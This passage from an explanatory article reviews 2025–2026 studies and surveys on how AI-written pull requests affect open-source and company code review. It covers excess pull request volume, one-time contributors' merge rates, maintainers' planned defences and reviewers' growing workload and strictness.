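DataFusion's experience suggests that strangers cause most of the pressure, but a larger study of earlier data doesn't support that. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined 294 popular repositories from 2023 to 2025. It used the first two years to predict how many pull requests would arrive in 2025, then compared the prediction with the actual number.

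The repositories received 6.8% more pull requests than predicted, or about 520 extra a week. Repeat contributors accounted for about 497 of those, and one-time contributors for about 25, or roughly one extra pull request per repository every 12 weeks. Weekly pull requests to one project, Elastic's Kibana, rose from 364 in 2024 to 545 in 2025, an increase equal to about a third of the total excess.

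One-time contributors did fare worse. The share of their pull requests that developers merged was 18% lower than predicted, a gap of about nine percentage points. The cause could be worse submissions, stricter maintainers or both. The method also attributes any departure from the earlier trend to AI, whatever caused it.

The data stop before the agents of 2026, so they don't contradict Lamb. But a project that assumes strangers are the problem should check its own records first, because a limit that exempts regular contributors wouldn't have affected most of the 2025 increase.

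Afroz and colleagues also asked 229 open-source practitioners which defences they would probably adopt. Tighter automated checks were the most common choice, at 73%, and 71% would close without review any pull request with obvious warning signs. Only 39% would require contributors to verify their identity or get an endorsement from a trusted member.

### What reviewers report

Surveys can cover private companies, whose records outsiders rarely see. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished the questionnaire. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

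CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells an AI code reviewer and benefits if companies believe that their reviewers can't cope. The other answers support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Two thirds of respondents say pull requests have grown. Since their organisation adopted AI, 38% say reviews have become slower and 25% say reviews have become faster.

In the survey, 82% of respondents say developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before it merges. Yet 58% say they understand the code's intent but not every detail, and another 11% mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. A company could therefore truthfully say that people review its AI-written code even if most of them don't fully understand it.

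*Who Pays the Review Cost?*, an October 2026 academic survey, covers 239 practitioners in 31 countries. The researchers found them mainly through public repositories and LinkedIn, so the sample leans towards people who review code publicly and had time to answer. Of the respondents, 77.8% report having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 57.7% call the increase moderate or significant.

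These reviewers say they have become stricter. About two thirds want tests to pass before they start on an AI-written pull request, and nearly as many put off reviewing one with a vague, generic description. If reorganised code is meant to work as before and passes its tests, 52.3% would probably accept it from a person without further explanation, but only 19.7% would accept it from an AI.

That seems to conflict with the rising approvals in the habituation study. The AI question always came second, which may have encouraged people to give a different answer, and the researchers treat the gap as an upper limit. Reviewers may also be wary of AI-written code in general but relaxed about the one agent they work with every day, or they may be less strict than they say.

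Many organisations couldn't tell from their own records whether review is keeping pace. In the LeadDev survey, 24% of respondents say their organisation tracks no measures of code review, and more organisations track how much AI their developers use (30%) than how many defects reach customers (22%).
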